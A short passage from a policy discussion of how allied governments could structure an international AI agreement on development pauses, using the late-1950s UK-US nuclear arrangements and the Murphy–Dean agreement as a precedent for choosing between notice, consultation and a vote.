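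Voters can also push in the other direction. In the late 1950s, members of the British parliament complained that Britain's arrangements with the United States on nuclear use were too vague, and the government then negotiated the more detailed Murphy–Dean agreement. An AI agreement could allow for both attitudes by letting each ally choose between notice, consultation and a vote on pauses, and change its choice later. If a government chose a vote, its parliament might ask how the government had used it.
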